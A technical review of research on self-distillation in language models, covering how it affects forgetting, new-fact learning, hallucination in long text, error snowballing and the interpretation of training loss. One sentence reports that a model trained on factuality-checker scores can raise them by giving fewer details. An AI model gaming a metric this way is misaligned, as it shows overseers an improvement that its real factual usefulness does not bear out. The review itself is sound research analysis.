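Suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, and the first part of the expression is 0.5 for the answer "Greece". If Bergadena's key has an overlap of 0.8 with Milan's, the score of "Greece" for Milan rises by 0.4. If "Italy" was ahead by only 0.3 and its own score hardly changes, the model now places Milan in Greece. With a random label whose overlap is 0.05, the rise is 0.025 and Milan stays in Italy. (These numbers are invented.)

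The theory also suggests why a penalty on the output probabilities works better than one on the weights. The damage appears as a shift in the scores of competing answers, which KL divergence measures directly, whereas the size of a weight change doesn't indicate which old facts it will affect. In one test, matching the teacher on its 76 most likely tokens protected old facts about as well as matching it on the full vocabulary. Matching it on 76 random tokens did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

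This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't rule out a learned habit of guessing, because the model could already answer all the held-out questions. A model trained on a million random labels might keep its knowledge of Milan and still name a country for any label it has never seen.

### Learning new facts from a better-informed teacher

For their knowledge experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues used nine Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, totaling about 200,000 tokens. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers from the articles. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the teacher saw both the article and the answer. GPT-5-mini graded the results.

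| Method | Every detail correct | Correct information, nothing false | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Further training on the articles as plain text | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

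The middle column comes closest to measuring hallucination. The model trained with ordinary fine-tuning failed that column's standard on 5% of questions, and the self-distilled model failed it on none. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, don't refer to a particular article, so the student had to combine what it had learned with other knowledge. However, the grader had only a short reference answer for comparison, so it could have missed an invented detail that the reference didn't cover.

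This seems to conflict with the biography results, where copying a teacher that had documents made the student less accurate. The experiments differ in several ways, but probably the most important is that Shenfeld and colleagues tested the student on events it had studied, while Lin and colleagues tested theirs on people outside the training set. Lin's student could imitate the teacher's detailed style but had not seen the facts about those people.

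The method also depends on how well the model uses its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues tested several sizes of Qwen2.5, though on chemistry questions rather than the new facts. Self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with the 3-billion-parameter model, but scored 4 points higher with the 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points higher with the 14-billion-parameter model. Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

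### The model's own answers compared with a larger model's

In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small model needs a stronger teacher. They built a system that answers questions about a Samsung television, with a passage from the manual in its prompt. Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o each wrote 416 questions and answers from the same passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B on each set.

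The two models did about equally well. Three annotators judged 100 answers from each model and found 7 hallucinations after training on Llama's own text, 9 after training on GPT-4o's and 13 with no training. On 534 further questions, the manual supported 88.8% of the claims from the self-trained model and 89.6% of those from the GPT-4o-trained model, not a significant difference. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a model learns more reliably from text that is familiar to it, and that this makes up for the lower quality of its own answers. Their evidence is that the manual supported 91.0% of claims after training on a mix of the more familiar examples, and 88.3% after training on a mix of the less familiar ones.

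This result depended heavily on outside information. GPT-4o corrected both training sets, and the manual was in the prompt during training and use. In an earlier test on 50 questions, Llama trained on its own uncorrected answers scored 88.0%, below the untrained model's 90.8%. The best version was also trained on 100 examples in which the passage did not fit the question and the right response was to say that the manual section gave no answer. It produced 6 hallucinations in 100 answers.

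Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* that fine-tuning on a single correct token at each position makes models overconfident. They therefore added a second loss term that trains the student to match a teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens. After training on general instructions, the students summarised news articles. On short BBC summaries, the share that a classifier judged consistent with the article rose from 73.8% to 76.2% for Llama 2, from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama 3.1 and from 76.0% to 77.6% for Qwen2.5, each at its best setting. A second measure of hallucination gave mixed results and sometimes fell.

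The teachers were larger models from the same families as the students, so the experiment doesn't test self-distillation. It also covers only faithfulness to a supplied article, not facts recalled from memory. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a student may inherit the hallucinations of a poorly calibrated teacher.

### Keeping old knowledge keeps old errors

If the teacher sees a solution that the student can't see, training moves the student towards a level of confidence that only the solution justifies. A teacher that is an earlier snapshot of the student, given the same prompt, instead moves the student back towards its earlier answers. If those answers included "I don't know", the snapshot should help to preserve that response too, although Kaplan and colleagues did not test this.

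The same pull preserves false beliefs. Suppose the snapshot gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.2. If the training set includes the question with the right answer, the formula above gives targets of 0.35 for "Sydney" and 0.60 for "Canberra". The correction comes entirely from the supplied answer, and the teacher's predictions weaken it. If the training set doesn't include the question, nothing in the loss favours "Canberra", and a perfect anchor would keep "Sydney" at 0.7.

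Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 falsely. Ordinary fine-tuning on other facts makes it forget 9 of the 60, so it gives 49 false answers. With an anchor, it forgets 1 and gives 41 false answers. The anchor prevents eight hallucinations, but the model still gives one more false answer than it did before training.

Two sets of measurements fit this account. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts the model barely knew, for which its most likely answer was always wrong in their initial test. Accuracy on these facts started at roughly 16% and fell to about 14% with ordinary fine-tuning and 13% with self-distillation, so the anchor gave no benefit. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on three unrelated skills and then ran TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions. The original model scored 47.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score to between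 36.8% and 39.8%, while self-distillation left it between 46.5% and 47.3%, preserving nearly all of the model's resistance to misconceptions but not improving it.

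## Why is long text more exposed to error?

Most of the factual tests described so far use short questions with one answer each. A biography or report contains dozens of claims, and it is more exposed to error for four reasons: it has more claims to get right, one false claim may lead to another, the model runs out of facts it can state reliably, and self-distillation gives weaker guidance late in a response. The evidence that models run out of reliable facts is stronger than the evidence that one false claim leads to another.

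### More claims in each response

Suppose that each claim in a response has a 95% chance of being true and that the claims are independent. The chance that all the claims are true is about 60% for ten claims and about 21% (0.95³⁰) for thirty. For a thirty-claim response to be entirely true half the time, each claim would need a 97.7% chance of being true. Longer responses still have 5% false claims on average, but they are much less likely to have none.

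Real errors are not independent, because a model is more accurate on some subjects than others. If half the responses are about familiar people, with 99% of claims correct, and half are about less familiar people, with 91% correct, the average is still 95%. About 40% of thirty-claim responses would then have no errors, and most errors would be in the responses about less familiar people.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the biographies GPT-4o wrote contained about 60 factual claims after the first sentence. Outside sources supported 90.8% of them, which leaves five or six errors in a typical biography. A student that learns to copy such text will copy some false claims from almost every example. Discarding every response with an error would leave little to train on; in the example with independent errors, it would remove 79% of the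 responses.

### Do false claims lead to more false claims?

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "hallucination snowballing" for when a model builds on its own mistake with further false claims, including ones it can recognise as false when they are presented separately. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 1,500 yes/no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

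The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before working out the answer, and then justified what they had said. GPT-4, for example, stated that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but answered "No" when the researchers asked separately whether 13 divides 9677. GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the questions right, but in a new conversation it recognised 87% of its false justifications as false. ChatGPT recognised 67%.

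Missing knowledge can't explain those justifications, so the experiment is good evidence that snowballing happens. It doesn't show how common snowballing is in ordinary prose, because Zhang, Press and colleagues chose questions that a model can't answer in a single step but tends to answer immediately. When they asked the models to reason first, most of the errors disappeared. The researchers suggest that snowballing also occurs in open-ended text, but only as a hypothesis.

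Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether errors tend to follow other errors in open-ended text. Qwen3 models of four sizes wrote on 401 topics, and a Claude model with web search split each response into claims and labelled them as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then calculated the relative risk, which is the rate of unsupported claims after an unsupported claim divided by the rate after a supported one. Some topics are harder than others, so Chakrabarti repeated the calculation using only mixed responses, which contain at least one claim of each kind.

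| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim (mixed) | Unsupported after an unsupported claim (mixed) | Relative risk (mixed) | Relative risk (all responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.85 |

Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models. The relative risk of an error after a false claim, compared with after a true one, does rise with model size. But in mixed responses, the difference between the two error rates is nearly the same for all models except the smallest, at 20 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 21 for the two larger ones. The relative risk rises because larger models make fewer errors after a true claim, which makes a similar difference larger in proportion.

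The comparison also can't show that one false claim causes the next. Suppose that half the topics are easy, with 20% of claims false, and half are hard, with 60% false, and that no claim influences any other. A false claim is then more likely to come from a hard topic, so the next claim in the same response is also more likely to be false. It is false 50% of the time after a false claim and 33% after a true one, a relative risk of 1.5. Restricting the data to mixed responses reduces this problem but does not remove it, because easy and hard topics both produce them.

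Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested causation more directly by making a detail false in the first sentence of each GPT-4o biography and having the model continue from there. In their example, Harrison Ford's birth date changes from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. They checked every fact against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, against search results.

| Part of the biography | Supported facts, original start | Supported facts, altered start |
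|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The false detail had almost no effect on what followed. Because the researchers changed the sentence themselves, the topic was equally difficult in both versions, which may not be true in Chakrabarti's comparison. But the change was small, as the altered sentences were still 83% accurate and little else in an actor's biography depends on the exact date of birth. A false profession or nationality might have affected more of the text. The errors were also artificial, whereas a model's own errors tend to occur where its knowledge is poor. The experiment covers one model.

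The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in consecutive facts within each biography, and almost none between facts further apart. For yes-or-no data like these, the correlation roughly equals the difference between the two rates in Chakrabarti's comparison. For Qwen3-8B, that difference is 0.42 across all responses and 0.21 in mixed ones. The association shrinks as the controls for topic get stricter, although the models also differ.

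Another experiment in Chakrabarti's paper used a larger model from the same family to intervene while a model was writing. After the first unsupported claim, the procedure compared the two models' predictions. Where they diverged strongly, it reduced the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was far from average, while keeping the average fixed. This lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74% in six models, which is good evidence that a better-informed model can prevent later errors. But that first claim stayed in the text, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would have written without it.

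There is therefore good evidence that errors snowball when a model commits to an answer and then has to justify it. In biographies, a false detail seems to affect later text only weakly and briefly. Off-policy self-distillation could still reinforce the first kind of snowballing, because a student that copies a false answer also copies the argument for it.

### Running out of reliable facts

Errors also become more common as responses get longer. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, sources supported 94.5% of the facts at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500 words. For descriptions of subjects such as the Hendra virus, the supported share fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

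One possible cause is how much earlier text the model has to process. In a test of this, the model wrote biographies in two sections. The first, on the person's early life, varied from about 100 to 400 words, while the second was always 200 words about the person's career. As the first section got longer, the accuracy of the second hardly changed, going from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section covered personal life instead, the accuracy of the second rose slightly.

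A further experiment tested whether the model was running out of facts it had learned about a topic. It compared 400-word responses on a single topic, such as early life, with 400-word responses divided equally between two topics. Across requests, both versions covered the same topics at the same total length. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when each response covered two topics. For early life and personal life, for example, it was 85.4% with two topics per response and 82.5% with one.

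A judge's biography illustrates the pattern. The 100-word version correctly gives the dates of his term as chief justice of an Indian high court, which began in 2010. The 200-word version adds the false claim that he rose to that position in 2009. Zhao, Liu and colleagues call this facts exhaustion and consider it the main cause of the decline. Their evidence is indirect because they could not examine GPT-4o's internal knowledge, but their controls make the other two explanations less likely.

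Facts exhaustion could also explain part of Chakrabarti's results. If later claims are about more obscure details, false claims will tend to occur next to each other even if none causes another. Chakrabarti estimates that the rate of unsupported claims rises from 21% at the start of a response to about 42% at the end for Qwen3-8B, and from 11% to about 28% for Qwen3-32B. The larger model's rate rises by a greater proportion but stays lower throughout.

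Training that encourages detail can lead a model to write beyond what it has learned. After Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 to prefer biographies written with retrieved documents, its own biographies contained about eleven more claims on average, but the number of supported claims fell from 14.4 to 12.7.

### Weaker supervision late in a response

A false claim often depends on very few tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token biography contains one false two-token date. If the training loss weights all tokens equally, those two carry 0.2% of the weight. They may account for more of the loss if the teacher's predictions there differ sharply from the student's. For example, if the KL divergence were 3 at each of the two tokens and 0.1 at every other, they would contribute about 6% of the total. If the teacher hasn't learned the date either, its predictions there will be close to the student's, and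 the loss will not reveal the error.

Late tokens may receive no supervision, because trainers often limit the length of rollouts to save computing time. With the 1,024-token limit that Radevski and colleagues used, the second half of a 2,000-token essay would get no targets, and facts exhaustion would make errors more common there.

Even without a limit, the teacher has to predict the next token after whatever the student has already written. Suppose the teacher's document says that a chemist was born in Prague, but the student writes that she was born in Vienna. The teacher can favour "Prague" at that position, but once the student has written "Vienna", both models have to continue from it. The teacher can then favour a correction, but it can't remove the word. If the student goes on to describe her Viennese childhood, the teacher can't both agree with the document and continue the passage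 coherently.

In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how well a teacher recovers from such text in mathematics. They sampled solutions from Qwen3 models and used the known answers to sort them into correct and incorrect. They then cut off each solution at different points and asked the teacher, which had extra information such as a reference solution, to finish it. The more of an incorrect student solution the teacher had to continue from, the less often it reached the right answer. When it continued from correct solutions, its accuracy stayed stable or improved as the student's text got longer.

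Part of this pattern follows from the design. If the cut comes at the very end, nothing is left to complete, so correct solutions stay correct and incorrect ones stay incorrect. The decline before that point still shows that access to privileged information does not always lead to a correct answer once a solution has gone wrong.

Wang and colleagues changed the training based on this finding. The student receives targets throughout correct solutions, with forward KL, but only near the start of incorrect ones, with reverse KL to discourage tokens the student overrates. To choose the cutoff, they tracked the teacher's average uncertainty along correct and incorrect solutions and found where the two curves last crossed. For Qwen3-4B, this was after 100 tokens.

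Across three mathematics competitions, Qwen3-4B averaged 61.1% before training, 62.6% with ordinary on-policy self-distillation and 64.9% with the new method. A method that stops every rollout early, whether or not it is correct, reached 61.4%. Ordinary self-distillation on mathematics also lowered the model's programming benchmark score from 60.3% to 49.2%, while the new method lowered it only to 54.1%. The competitions have only 30 problems each. The new method also needs an answer key, so it depends on an external reward signal.

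### Are early or late targets more reliable?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, seem to find the opposite, that the teacher's early targets are less reliable. They began with Qwen3-4B solutions that had reached the right answer. In each, they looked for positions where the teacher, which had the answer in its prompt, spread its probability over several tokens. They inserted each of the teacher's preferred alternatives and let the student finish the solution without the answer in its prompt. If the student usually failed, they counted the teacher's target at that position as unreliable.

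Only 8 positions were unreliable, compared with 271 where the alternatives still led to the right answer. The unreliable ones were mostly early. After adjusting for differences between problems, a randomly chosen unreliable position came before a randomly chosen reliable one about 83% of the time (confidence interval 66% to 95%). The teacher's uncertainty distinguished unreliable positions from reliable ones much less well, at 57% or less, where 50% is chance. Because there were so few unreliable positions, the size of the effect is uncertain.

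| | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Student solutions | Correct and incorrect | Correct only |
| Positions tested | Cuts at increasing lengths | Points where the teacher was undecided |
| Model that finishes the solution | Teacher, with privileged information | Student, without the answer |
| Result at later positions | Worse on incorrect solutions, stable or better on correct ones | Better |

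The results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Late in a correct solution, most of the work is done, so almost any sensible next token still leads to the answer. Early on, an unusual choice of method can leave the student with a solution it can't finish without help. Wang and colleagues saw the teacher get worse only on incorrect solutions, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

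Liu and colleagues responded by giving later tokens more weight. In their main version, a token one-tenth of the way through a response has a weight of about 0.34, and one halfway through has about 0.91. This weighting raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.0 point on the 2024 AIME and 1.1 points on the 2025 AIME, compared with ordinary on-policy self-distillation. Averaged over four benchmarks, the gain was between 0.35 and 0.50 points for each of three models, so weighting by position made only a small difference.

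Without an external reward, developers can't tell which of the two findings applies to a given response. Its late targets are probably the most useful if the response is correct and the least useful if it has gone wrong. A biography is even harder to classify because it usually contains both true and false claims, so it fits neither case. Neither study tested factual text, and the experiment with altered first sentences suggests that an early mistake may harm a biography less than a calculation.

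### No single answer to check

A mathematics solution can be thousands of tokens long and still end in one number. A script can compare that number with a key. It can also group several solutions by their answers and choose the most common answer, as one of the procedures in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) does. A biography has no single final answer to compare. Two versions may agree about a person's career but disagree about her birthplace, and either one may leave out facts that the other includes. Voting would require working out which claims are about the same thing and then comparing them individually.

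*Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (2026) notes that open-ended tasks often lack both reference solutions and reliable automatic checks. Its method instead gives the teacher one of the model's own attempts as context. That attempt may contain errors, and developers cannot rely on the model to find them. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that Llama models judged their own claims much less accurately in long text than in short answers to trivia questions.

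The usual alternative is to split a response into claims and check each against outside evidence, which is slow. According to Zhao, Liu and colleagues, SAFE, a widely used checker, takes about 28 minutes and costs $0.49 per response when its steps run one after another. FActScore takes less than a minute but matched human annotations on only 70% of facts, compared with 84% for SAFE. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds that a model trained on scores from such checks can raise them by giving fewer details.

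The scores also depend on choices that have little to do with the model. Amatya and colleagues found that common measures count true claims even when they don't answer the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 points for every training method that produced long answers. Changing the evidence source or the model that judges the claims affected the results more than any of the five training methods did. A difference of a point or two between methods is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

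### Has anyone measured the effect on long text?

Researchers have measured claim-level accuracy before and after self-distillation without a reward, but only in its off-policy form. The main example is the biography experiment of Lin and colleagues. Copying the biographies lowered accuracy slightly when the model had written them from memory, and by more when it had written them with documents. The test covered only 183 people, so the smaller drop could be noise.

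A literature search found no equivalent measurement for on-policy self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on long responses from Alpaca but tested its factual knowledge with short questions. So it is still unknown whether on-policy training makes long factual text more or less accurate, and this can't be inferred from the mathematics results.

The closest evidence comes from Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026). In *Only Say What You Know*, they first trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to leave the unreliable material out of the final answer. They created the training labels by checking claims against search results, and used GPT-5 to rewrite the answers to match. They then used on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote its own responses and a stronger teacher supplied a target for each token.

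The results were scored with VeriScore, which combines the share of claims that search results support with credit for the number of supported claims. Across five sets of long-form prompts, Qwen3-4B averaged 60.6 before training, 63.2 after the first stage and 66.1 after on-policy distillation. Qwen3-8B rose from 65.6 to 69.1 and then 70.6, but its score on biographies did not improve during distillation (49.7 before and 49.6 after). On-policy distillation can therefore accompany better factual writing when the teacher is stronger than the student and the procedure has already used outside evidence. A teacher that is a copy of the student has neither advantage unless its context provides one.

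A direct test of on-policy self-distillation would need to compare responses of the same length, because the method often shortens responses and shorter text tends to be more accurate even without training.

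## What does the training loss show, and what does it hide?

In self-distillation, the training loss measures only how closely the student agrees with the teacher, not whether either is correct. The KL divergence is zero whenever the two models' probabilities match, even if both give "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 as the capital of Australia. Developers may still be tempted to judge a training run by its loss, because the software already computes it at every step, while checking long text claim by claim is slow and expensive.

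A high loss is also hard to interpret, because in most versions of the method the loss can't reach zero however well training goes.

### The loss floor when the student copies text

In off-policy self-distillation, the average loss at one position is the cross-entropy, which splits into the teacher's entropy H(q) and the forward KL:

−Σᵥ q(v) ln p(v) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where H(q) = −Σᵥ q(v) ln q(v). The KL divergence can't be negative, so the loss can't fall below H(q). For example, if the teacher begins its biographies with one of three words, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the floor at that position is 0.80 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) A student that matches the teacher perfectly still has a loss of 0.80 there.

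This floor applies to fresh samples. After many passes through one fixed set of biographies, the student can memorise which word starts each one. The training loss then drops below 0.80 even though the student has moved away from the teacher's probabilities.

Loss values from different datasets are not comparable either. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of Qwen and Llama models on four datasets that differed about twentyfold in response tokens per example. This token count explained 58% of the variation in final loss for Qwen and 61% for Llama, while the loss before training explained 1% and 2%. With only four datasets, the token count may partly reflect other differences between them.

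Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that once training with forward KL or cross-entropy has converged, the student's average entropy equals its average cross-entropy with the teacher on the training data. A student that can't match its teacher therefore ends up less certain than the teacher. They confirmed this in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The result doesn't address whether the student is right, and it doesn't apply to reverse KL, which usually leaves the student more certain than its teacher.

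### The loss floor when the teacher has hidden context

Hidden context creates another floor. Take one prompt and one stretch of text so far. Let P(c) be the probability of context c, q_c the teacher's distribution when it sees c, and q̄ the average of these distributions over all contexts. For any student distribution p,

Σ_c P(c) KL(q_c ‖ p) = Σ_c P(c) KL(q_c ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

This follows from splitting each ln(q_c/p) into ln(q_c/q̄) + ln(q̄/p) and averaging. The student can reduce KL(q̄ ‖ p) to zero by outputting the average q̄, but it can't change the remaining sum. That sum is the conditional mutual information between the context and the next token, which is the information the context carries about the next token beyond what the student's own input provides.

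In the birth-year example, the teacher gives the documented year a probability of 1, while the average gives each of the two years 0.5, so the floor on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69 nats. Before training, the student gives each year 0.15, and the loss is −ln 0.15, or about 1.90 nats. Training removes the 1.20 nats above the floor by teaching the student never to say "I don't know". The loss falls by almost two-thirds even though false answers become more common.

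If a hundred years were equally likely, the training loss could not fall below ln 100, or 4.6 nats, unless the student memorised each person's year. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* makes the same qualification for mathematics, where each problem has one reference solution that a capable student could in principle work out.

In the random-bit task from *PAST*, the model learns nothing from a teacher that is always correct, and the training loss starts at its minimum of ln 2 per token and stays there.

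With reverse KL, the best student is the rescaled geometric mean, and the loss has a different floor. *Flux-OPD* (2026) shows that this floor is −ln Z, where Z is the sum of the geometric mean over all tokens before rescaling. If the teacher gives the documented year a probability of 0.98 and the other two answers 0.01 each, the floor is 1.57 nats with reverse KL and 0.63 with forward KL. The higher floor with reverse KL doesn't mean that training went worse.

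These floors assume the full divergence, but Zhao and colleagues cap each vocabulary token's contribution at 0.05. In one set of measurements from *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, the cap removed 97% of the positive part of the KL divergence on rollouts with a correct answer and 94% on the others. In the birth-year example, the capped loss is 0.05 whether the student declines 70% of the time or always guesses. The cap also stops the loss from pushing the student towards the year, so the student would learn neither the fact nor the guess from this token.

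### Reading a loss curve

The training loss typically falls quickly and then flattens. Much of the early fall probably comes from format and style. For Qwen3-1.7B, *Overcoming Scaling Limits* attributes 55.0% of the initial gap between teacher and student to the template that switches on thinking mode, 15.4% to the heading and instructions around the reference solution, and only 29.6% to the solution itself. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the solution's share was 17.3%.

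Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, compared two kinds of teacher. With a separate, larger teacher that saw only what the student saw, the KL divergence fell steadily. With a copy of the student that saw the reference solution, it dropped for a few steps and then levelled off near its initial value. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps. They attribute the plateau to the information floor. That is plausible, but nobody can measure the floor from a training run, because computing it would require knowing every possible context for each piece of text. In on-policy training, the floor also moves as the student's writing changes.

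A flat stretch in the training loss could mean that the student has acquired the teacher's knowledge, that the loss can't fall any further, or that the two models share an error. The table shows four possible states of the student in the birth-year example, where the teacher always assigns a probability of 1 to a single year.

| State of the student | Loss on the year | True answers | False answers |
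|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true year, like the teacher | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Gives the same false year as the teacher | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses between two years | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| Still declines 70% of the time | 1.90 | 15% | 15% |

The student with the highest loss makes fewer false statements than two of the others. The best and worst rows both have a loss of zero.

Averaging the loss over tokens makes the curve even harder to interpret, because a short date has little weight in a long biography. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that training on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 produced a lower average loss than training on another model's solutions. The loss on key reasoning words was about the same, but DeepSeek-R1's text had more routine tokens, such as those in "3 + 2 = 5", which lowered the average.

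A model can also keep learning while its average loss looks flat. In the synthetic arithmetic-style task in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), the loss on each answer stayed at its starting level, then dropped to almost zero over a short period, at a different time for each answer. A model could therefore learn a rare fact, or adopt a rare falsehood, with no visible change in the average loss.

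### A stronger signal is not a more useful one

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* measures the training signal directly. Li, Xue and colleagues took two responses to each of 2,048 mathematics problems from untrained students. They kept these responses fixed while computing the teacher's probabilities with four kinds of text in its prompt, including a worked solution to an unrelated problem as a control. The table gives averages over ten models.

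| Text in the teacher's prompt | Forward KL | Positions with KL above 0.05 | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.016 | 2.9% | 98.0% |
| Unrelated problem and solution | 0.054 | 14.9% | 95.0% |
| Full solution | 0.108 | 20.3% | 93.3% |
| Full solution and its thinking passage | 0.179 | 30.8% | 90.6% |

The unrelated solution produced half as much divergence as the correct solution and more than three times as much as the correct answer. A large part of the loss can therefore come from text that is unrelated to the problem.

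To see which signals helped, the researchers trained five models with the first three kinds of text. When rollouts could be up to 1,024 tokens long, average accuracy on four competitions fell by 5.0 points with the answer only and by 1.0 point with either the unrelated or the full solution. With a limit of 256 tokens, it fell by 3.7 points with the answer only and by 0.7 with the unrelated solution, but rose by 0.9 with the full solution. The answer alone gave the weakest signal but lowered accuracy the most, so a loss that starts near zero does not guarantee that training is harmless. The strongest signal, which came from adding the thinking passage to the full solution, also lowered accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.0% before training, 35.3% after training with the full solution, and 30.8% when the thinking passage was added.

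Whether the supplied answer was correct made little difference. On problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B scored 39.9% when its teacher was given the correct answer, 40.8% with one kind of wrong answer, and 42.2% with another.

The change in KL divergence during training was no better a guide. This comparison covers five of the ten models, trained with full solutions and the 256-token limit.

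| Model | KL, first ten steps | KL, last ten steps | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.261 | 0.458 | +4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.226 | 0.412 | −1.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.193 | 0.377 | −2.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.206 | 0.204 | +3.4 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 0.112 | 0.087 | −0.6 |

The KL divergence can rise even though training is meant to reduce it, because the loss caps large terms and the student keeps writing new text. Li, Xue and colleagues found that when the student's entropy and gradient size rose together, the model was collapsing into repetition or corrupted text. Accuracy could still fall gradually while the curve stayed stable. The default runs used a single random seed, so small differences between conditions may be noise, but the mismatch between KL divergence and accuracy recurs across models.

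### Does the reference solution contribute anything?

If the loss mostly reflects the teacher's mode and prompt format, a better score after training doesn't show that the student learned from the solutions. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu et al. (2026) tested this by reproducing the methods of Zhao et al. and Hübotter et al. They used Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, with four random seeds.

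In experiments with Zhao and colleagues' method, the student always wrote its training responses with thinking mode off. The researchers varied whether the teacher used thinking mode and whether it saw the right solution, no solution or the solution to a different problem. These are Qwen3-8B's average scores on three mathematics competitions, tested with thinking on and off.

| Teacher | Solution shown | Thinking on | Thinking off |
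|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| Thinking | Correct | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| Thinking | None | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Thinking | From another problem | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| Not thinking | Correct | 64.6% | 19.5% |
| Not thinking | None | 64.5% | 20.4% |
| Not thinking | From another problem | 64.9% | 19.1% |

The correct solution gave no advantage in any column. Across all models and settings, it was the best choice in 3 of 18 comparisons, each time by less than a point. The teacher's thinking mode did matter, because the student learned from it to reason at length even with thinking mode off. In up to 69.9% of such responses, the student wrote a stray copy of the marker that normally closes a thinking passage.

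With thinking on, the best version improved the smallest Qwen3 model by 7.4 points but the three larger ones by only 0.8 to 2.2. These figures may overstate the gains, because the researchers report the best checkpoint of each run.

Hübotter and colleagues measured programming scores on the same problems they used for training. Adhinarta and colleagues therefore split the problems into two halves and trained on one, holding back some of its test cases. After 200 steps, accuracy on the unseen half had changed as follows.

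| Model | Self-distillation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 points | +3.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 points | +4.9 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 points | +2.6 points |

Self-distillation still raised accuracy by 17 to 18 points on unseen test cases for the problems used in training. The original result was therefore real, but it measured success on problems the model had trained on. Similarly, training Qwen3-8B by self-distillation on questions from one of four sciences improved its score in that science but lowered its average score in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points. GRPO raised that average slightly.

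They also examined the training update itself. If g is the direction in which a method moves the weights and η is the size of the step, a small step changes the expected reward J by about

η ⟨∇J, g⟩

so it helps only if g and the reward gradient ∇J point in broadly the same direction. An ideal teacher would multiply the probability of every correct response by the same factor. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that, for a single prompt with a pass-or-fail reward, matching such a teacher moves the weights in exactly the direction of ∇J. They then estimated ∇J on held-out problems and computed its cosine similarity with each method's gradient before training.

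On mathematics, all 24 self-distillation versions on the four Qwen3 models had negative similarity, from −0.205 to −0.067. The six versions on Qwen3-8B ranged from −0.172 to −0.157, while GRPO with thinking off scored +0.118. On code, Hübotter and colleagues' method scored −0.167 on Qwen3-8B, while GRPO scored +0.121. The results for Olmo on mathematics were too close to zero to interpret.

The self-distillation gradients were nearly identical from seed to seed, with noise scores of at most 0.05, where zero means no noise. GRPO's scores were between 1.97 and 4.11. A smooth, repeatable training run can therefore still move the model in an unhelpful direction.

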